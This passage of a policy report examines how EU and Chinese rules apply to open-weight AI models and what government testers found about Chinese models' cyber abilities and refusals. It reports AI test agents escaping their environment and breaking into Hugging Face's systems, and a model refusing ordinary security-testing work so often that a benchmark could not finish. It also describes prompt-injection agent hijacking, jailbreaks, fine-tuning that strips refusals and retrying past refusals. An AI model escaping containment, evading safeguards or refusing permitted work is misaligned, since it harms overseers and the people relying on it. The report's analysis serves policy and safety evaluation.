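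The two duties that still apply under the exemption both concern training data, which is sensible because nobody can tell from the published weights what a model was trained on. The case for dropping the documentation is weaker, because a company that downloads a model can test it but cannot tell from the files which tests the developer ran or what the developer decided to ignore.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because an open licence does nothing to reduce the most severe harms, and the developer cannot recall the weights if such a harm occurs.

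### Two Mistral models

Mistral released Mistral Large 3 and Devstral 2 in December 2025, after the duties took effect on 2 August, so the later deadline of August 2027 for older models does not apply to them.

Mistral released Large 3 with downloadable weights under an Apache 2.0 licence, so it can skip both kinds of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The European Open Source AI Index found no information on that data, so either Mistral had not published an adequate summary or the index did not count the one it had published.

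Devstral 2's modified MIT licence excludes companies above a revenue limit. That limit closely resembles the ones the guidelines rule out, so Devstral 2 would very probably lose the exemption. Mistral would then have to prepare documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Mistral might argue that a programming model is not general-purpose, but that argument would be weak for a model that can write text and code for almost any purpose.

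Training compute could override all this. Mistral says Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so by the usual estimate it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 41 trillion training tokens. Devstral 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token and would reach that threshold after about 14 trillion. If Mistral trained both on similar amounts of text, Devstral 2, which is smaller and has the stricter licence, is more likely to have crossed the threshold.

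### What the Code of Practice requires

CSET points out that the Act does not explain in practical terms how a developer should "assess and mitigate" systemic risk. A voluntary code provides the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

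The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral and Cohere as signatories, but none of the other mid-size developers surveyed. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code. Developers that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer first writes a safety framework that sets out its risk levels and the safeguards for each. It must then examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists these four. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers nearly the same risks under the title "Systemic Risk Management", the Act's term. DeepSeek has not signed the Code but may well have had European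 law in mind.

The developer decides whether to continue with the model by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also makes particular people responsible for each risk and gives them the staff, money and computing power they need. Before putting the model on the market, the developer writes a report for the AI Office on the tests and safeguards.

After a serious incident, the developer has two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

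Some of these steps fit open weights better than others. The chapter calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Few developers of open-weight models have reported testing their safeguards against such attacks. The chapter requires security against theft only until the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code states that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

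Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code of Practice, so the copyright commitments applied to its models immediately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these include respecting the signals that websites use to refuse automated copying and giving copyright holders a way to complain. The safety commitments take effect only when Mistral has a model with systemic risk.

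### No published framework

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reported in July 2026 that Mistral had signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework. The institute used evidence up to 3 June. It also found no public commitment from Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents. Mistral ranked last of the nine companies in the index and did not answer the institute's survey.

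No framework had been found by early December, although one on Mistral's own site could have been missed. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had found only a framework for moderating inputs. Mistral released the Shieldstral filter in August 2026, but it does not measure what a model can do. An automated summary of ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026) suggests that Mistral leaves much of the safety work on that open-weight model to the companies that deploy it.

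Mistral may be complying with the Code even though it has not published a framework. Signatories have to give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary may leave out commercial secrets and details that would help attackers.

Mistral could therefore be in one of three positions:

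- It has no model with systemic risk, and the Code does not yet require a framework.
- It has such a model and has given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see.
- It has such a model and no framework, which would break its commitments.

Outsiders, including a hospital that runs a Mistral model on its own servers, cannot tell which is true. But Mistral missed the Seoul commitments' February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, regardless of what it may have filed in Brussels.

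### Mistral's position on regulation

In 2025 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the AI Act far from ideal but in a "workable state", and said that it was not Europe's biggest problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of his remarks. That July he and other European executives signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on parts of the Act. Kroet (2025) reported that Mistral nevertheless signed the Code within weeks, while Meta refused because it thought the Code restricted innovation. In 2026 Mistral signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

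He is much more dismissive of extreme risks. In an earlier interview he said there was little scientific evidence for them, including the risk that language models could help make bioweapons. In February 2026 he called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and argued that some large companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

Mensch's concern about competition is reasonable, because a safety team costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. But a risk may be real whatever a company's motive for raising it. The modified gpt-oss-120b scored high on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which does not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon but is a good reason to test other models.

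Mensch thinks the biggest near-term risk is mass influence on how people think and vote. The Code treats harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, so his view supports at least part of the testing it requires.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish developers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

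The fixed amount of €15 million matters more for smaller companies. Yicai converts it to about RMB120 million, around a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue and far more than South Korea's maximum fine of $20,000. An order to withdraw a model could also lead hosting sites in Europe to remove it, though people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documents and representatives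 ready. Mätzler's firm sells representation to foreign companies, so it benefits when they take the rules seriously.

The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter to the European Council that urges EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the requests for information followed where necessary by evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

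The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their training compute. Open weights only partly help with checking compute, because anyone can count the parameters in the files, but the files do not record how many tokens the developer trained the model on.

Cooley reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postpones the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the open-source exemption in Article 53.

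One change does affect Mistral. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It would therefore supervise both Mistral's chatbot and the model inside it, while national authorities would normally supervise products that other companies build on Mistral's weights.

### Chinese and Korean models in Europe

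A developer without a European office can still have duties under the Act. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, as does selling access through an API. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding Europe in its terms. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes responsible for the model itself.

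The table shows how the exemption and the compute threshold apply to individual models. The third column is based on the assumption that the model does not pose systemic risk. "Missing" means the same as in the earlier tables.

| Developer and model | Licence | Open-source exemption | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | MIT | yes | 42 trillion |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | custom | doubtful | missing |
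| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | custom | very unlikely | 16 trillion |
| MiniMax, M4 | missing | missing | 25 trillion |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | missing | missing | 45 trillion |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | missing | missing | 51 trillion |
| DeepSeek, Upstage, Naver, Alibaba (Qwen), current flagships | missing | missing | missing |

Kimi K3 is the most likely to face the full set of duties because it needs the fewest training tokens to pass the threshold. Moonshot requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which probably rules out the exemption anyway, so it would at least need a European representative and documentation.

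GLM-5's training compute had reached about 68% of the threshold before reinforcement learning, which also counts towards the total. If Z.ai's later training increased that compute by half, the model would exceed the threshold and lose the exemption despite its MIT licence.

Z.ai could argue that its security review for GLM-5.3 is the kind of safety condition the guidelines allow. The argument is weak because the review depends on a company's revenue rather than on a dangerous use. LG's non-commercial licences for some of its older models fail the test more clearly.

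SK Telecom would probably have only the basic duties for A.X K2, which is at about 28% of the threshold. If the model's licence qualifies, the company could offer the weights in Europe with a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the Act would not require it to test for dangerous capabilities.

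## Chinese rules and industry standards

China's main rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, whereas duties under the EU's AI Act begin as soon as a developer offers weights for download in Europe. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all run public services in mainland China, so they have to test their models and file with the regulator. The required tests deal mainly with the content of a chatbot's answers and much less with whether the model could help someone cause severe harm.

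### From testing to launch

The binding regulation is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that more detailed standards support it. The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard (GB/T 45654), but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to launch. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft it.

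Suppose a start-up in Shanghai fine-tunes an open-weight model and wants to offer it as a health chatbot. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether it has to file. The duty covers public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed normally needs a simpler registration.
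2. It checks its training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use that source. It samples again after collecting the data, and filters everything before training.
3. It tests the model's answers and refusals against the standard.
4. It files the results. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a provider had to submit a safety assessment report when it filed. The provincial internet regulator reviews the application before the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides.
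5. It labels what the chatbot generates.
6. After launch, it monitors the service, handles complaints and suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal requests. It repeats the safety assessment after any important update.

The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible to users, such as a line of text on an image. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that made it, so that social media platforms can detect generated content. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out both labels.

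The table gives the standard's main pass marks.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | at least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |
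| Training data is acceptable, checked by people | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | at least 96% |
| Training data is acceptable, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | at least 98% |

The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. The questions a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The developer therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

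Under the standard, a start-up would have to update its test questions at least once a month and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last column adds up those minimums.

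| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 140 |
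| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | badly inaccurate medical advice | 40 |

The minimums come to 1,130 questions, and the developer chooses the other 870. None of the groups covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A request for ransomware might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a developer could meet the minimums without including any questions about hacking. The refusal test only has to cover the first two groups.

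Even a developer that included questions about hacking could pass with a dangerous model. If 20 of its 2,000 questions were about hacking, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could answer all ten with working attack code and still score 99%, well above the 90% pass mark. An average works reasonably well for offensive language, where one bad answer does limited damage, but poorly for rare, severe harms.

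### Weights without a service

The standard defines a service provider as one that offers generated content to the public through an interactive interface or an API. A developer that only uploads files to Hugging Face does neither, so it appears to fall outside these rules. If the Shanghai start-up turns the files into a chatbot, it becomes the provider. The Interim Measures also exclude companies that use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a Korean hospital that runs the same model on its own servers is outside their scope.

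The rules still affect the weights that people download abroad. The standard defines "model-generated content" as output straight from the model, before any other processing, so a developer cannot rely on a filter to reach the 90% pass mark. It has to train acceptable behaviour into the model, which is often the same model it publishes. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models are released with some political discipline already in their weights.

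Users can remove these political limits as they can other refusals. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The standard's model safety tests do not cover hostile fine-tuning, so a developer can pass without knowing how well its safeguards would withstand it.

The standard has rules for models that run on users' own devices. A phone maker has to activate the service through official channels, check the model's output with keyword lists or similar tools, and send security patches when the phone is online. This works because the phone maker keeps a connection to each device, which the developer of an open-weight model does not have.

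Liability might give developers another reason to be careful. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a software-based AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as systems become more autonomous. A court might therefore ask whether a developer skipped a test it should have run, though it is unclear how this would work for weights that someone else had modified.

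### Export rules for weights

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of these technologies, according to the ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This requirement can apply to model weights themselves. The ministries accepted public comments on the list until 15 November.

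A large model would be on the list if its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) attributes these thresholds to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. MiniMax's M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5 is far below the compute and parameter thresholds, but a later Z.ai model of the same size could still qualify by ranking in the top ten. The ranking threshold is the hardest to apply because a model's rank depends on the benchmark and can change within weeks.

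The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users. The table follows Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| Route abroad | Treatment under the proposed list |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | outside the export controls |
| Publishing the weights | automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the company applies |
| Installing the model on servers abroad | licence needed |
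| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | automatic licence possible |
| Technology that is already public | outside the export controls |

As a safety measure, this arrangement is backwards because it puts the stricter requirement on the more controlled transfer. Moonshot would need a full licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Singapore, whose identity it could check, but could get an automatic licence to give the same model to everyone. The bank could then download the weights itself. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to support open-source development while keeping track of important technology.

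The CCTV-linked account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Their services had been available abroad for years, as ChinaTechNews points out in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), but government oversight of transfers of the underlying technology is new. Registration gives officials advance notice of a release, but there is no sign that it involves a test for dangerous capabilities.

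Some of the proposed controls do concern such capabilities. The ministries want to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. They have not made clear whether the controls would cover a general-purpose model with these skills. If so, strict enforcement could block the release of a model like GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had already delayed because of its hacking ability. MiniMax's decision to offer M4's restricted abilities only to Chinese institutions would fit the proposed controls, although the company may have had other reasons.

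### Voluntary frameworks

Chinese authorities and companies have also agreed on voluntary safety principles. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 published its first version in September 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC guided the project, and many of the country's leading AI experts contributed to the second version. The framework therefore carries more weight than an ordinary industry document and can give developers an early indication of future rules.

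TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) includes a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface warns about automated cyberattacks and about AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control. Yet promoting innovation remains the "first priority" in its opening principles.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed at first. They promised to red-team their models, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. Like the Seoul commitments, these promises have no legal force, and a company that breaks them risks mainly its reputation.

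| Rule or document | Status | Does it cover a developer that only uploads weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | binding | no |
| National standard GB/T 45654 | recommended, but used for filing | no |
| Labelling rules (2025) | binding | largely no |
| Export registration (October 2026) | binding until the revised list takes effect | yes, if the technology is listed |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | voluntary | only as advice |
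| Industry alliance's commitments | voluntary | only if it signed |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | voluntary | only if it adopts the framework |

### Red lines and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework comes from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Developers can use it to decide when a model has become too dangerous to deploy. Concordia AI also wrote separate guidelines on open-weight models with Z.ai.

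The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied version 1.0, explains the approach. Below each red line, or intolerable level of risk, is a yellow line that serves as an early warning. The two lines create three zones:

- green, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough
- yellow, where the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over access
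- red, where it should suspend deployment, development or both

The laboratory looked at seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It considered three factors for each: where people would deploy the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. A developer that publishes weights cannot control the first two factors, so the same model could be in the green zone as a hosted service and in the yellow or red zone as a download.

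ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's release policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0. The laboratory has also kept using the approach, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the risk assessment in February. But a red line restrains a developer only if someone measures the risk and has the authority to stop a release. Under a voluntary framework, the developer can measure the risk itself and still release the model.

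### Political content or severe harm

Critics often describe China's AI rules as censorship with some safety language added. The tests required before launch are good evidence for this view. They must include at least 50 questions each on subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but need not include any on biological weapons. The filing duty depends on a service's power to shape opinion or mobilise people, so it does not apply to a model that is excellent at hacking but has no public service in China.

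The description fits the government's wider work less well. By late 2025, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory was describing the aim of the second Governance Framework as keeping technology under human control, according to China Daily. TC260's new working group on AI safety first met in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who also directs the laboratory, called on the group to anticipate frontier risks, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. In September, *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology.

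Zhou connects the people who wrote the voluntary red lines with the committee that writes national standards. Officials could add tests for cyber and biological risks to the filing process without a new law, but they did not do so in the 2025 standard. Chinese developers must test for political content before launching a chatbot, while testing for the most severe harms is still largely voluntary.

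### The debate over restricting open weights

As Chinese open-weight models became more capable during 2026, analysts began to ask whether the Chinese government would keep allowing their release. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might come to see some models as too dangerous to publish. He compared this with the American response to Mythos, which Anthropic had at first restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

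At the World AI Conference in Shanghai nine days later, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". He also asked for stronger risk awareness, "security and controllability", and better measures against loss of control. Webster argues that many observers read too much into the line about openness. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

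China has strong reasons to keep the weights open. Free models spread Chinese technology abroad, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also help start-ups that lack the chips to serve millions of users themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues find that government support contributed substantially to these models' success, but that its continuation is not guaranteed.

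Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this support. The government already monitors the platforms on which people could organise, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. The release of R1 1776 supports his argument, since Chinese companies kept publishing weights after an American company removed R1's political limits. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. A hacking tool works against Chinese hospitals and banks as well as foreign ones, and the government cannot control who downloads it.

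The export proposal in October revived the question. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was not stopping the flow of models but was making clear that it could. The automatic licences support her reading, because they allow releases to continue but officials could later make them harder to get. By December, Thorbecke was arguing in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry could no longer easily treat safety as secondary.

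Companies have begun to restrict some releases themselves. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that the changes at DeepSeek and MiniMax meant stricter thresholds for the most advanced models, "not an abandonment of open sourcing". Global Times is a state newspaper, so his comment probably reflects a position officials are comfortable with.

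A complete ban on open weights therefore looks unlikely in the near future, but case-by-case limits on the most capable models are quite plausible. The registration system could support such limits, because officials already learn about some releases before they happen. Before issuing a licence, they could ask for results from cyber and biology tests run with the model's refusals removed. An automatic licence would still make sense for weaker models.

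## What independent testers found

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In 2026, American and British government institutes and several private groups tested Chinese models, and their results mostly agreed. The strongest open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The open models refused many openly harmful requests but rarely refused hacking tasks that looked like ordinary security work. In separate experiments, mostly on smaller models, tampering could undo the trained refusals of every model tested.

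### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US agency CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The agency left the model's trained refusals in place and added no filters, so it tested the model as a company would first install it.

CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests, each a single message with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

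The agency also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. V8 runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 never refused, but ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time.

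GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model was to answer, not how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 published attacks worked. When a program kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This may be the most useful result in the assessment for a hospital that lets an assistant read its email, because an outsider who sends a message cannot change the model's weights.

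The table shows some of CAISI's scores for ability, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | missing | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
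| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

An ExploitBench score is the share of 16 milestones, from crashing a program to taking control of it, that a model reaches across 41 flaws. Because partial progress counts, GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 does not mean that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws. For these ability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' filters, which would have blocked some of the work and made the models look weaker.

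GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but scored far below them on ExploitBench and PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on its answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so public benchmarks probably overstated the model's ability.

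Other testers, using different tasks, were more impressed. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models on their benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A model can be very good at some security work and still struggle to build a complete attack on a browser.

### How many months behind

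CAISI combines a model's results into a single ability level, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each task. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If GLM-5.2 solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability and compares the release dates.

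The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to problems for experts. AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack without help.

| Model | Tester and subject | Similar closed model | Gap |
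|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | missing | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
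| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. In its tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

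The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to fix flaws before similar abilities become available without controls. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It scored 54.4 in Z.ai's own testing, compared with the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although the test set-ups may have differed.

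Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. A weaker model's average score can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve through repeated attempts, though extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

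### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their first results on 23 July 2026, a few days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
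| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | missing |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | missing | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | missing | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

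UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or security tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model would probably do worse against a well-run company. But many hospitals and small firms have weak defences. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

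### Why testers disagree about refusals

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded companies' safety frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 through a public API. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the same model refused most malicious cyber requests.

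| Tester | How it ran GLM-5.2 | What it asked for | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | own servers, no filters | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | most |
| CAISI | own servers, no filters | 10 ExploitBench tasks | none |
| SaferAI | public API | offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | none |
| AISI | not through Z.ai's own service | short cyber tasks and simulated networks | few or none |

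CAISI warns that testing a model through an API might give different results from its own tests. Using an API is unlikely to explain the contradiction, because any API filters should have made refusals more common in SaferAI's test, not less.

The wording of the tasks explains it better. CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, whereas an ExploitBench task describes a flaw and asks for a working attack, as a company might ask its security testers to do. GLM-5.2's refusals apparently depend more on the stated purpose than on the work requested. An attacker can leave the purpose out, so the refusals mostly stop people who say they intend harm.

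AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. A benchmark that allows only one attempt per request would count such a refusal as a success for the safeguard.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, and a company checking its own systems might find the model just as unhelpful. When some of OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

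Closed models have weak refusals too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance, so a hosted service can greatly reduce successful attacks by limiting repeated attempts.

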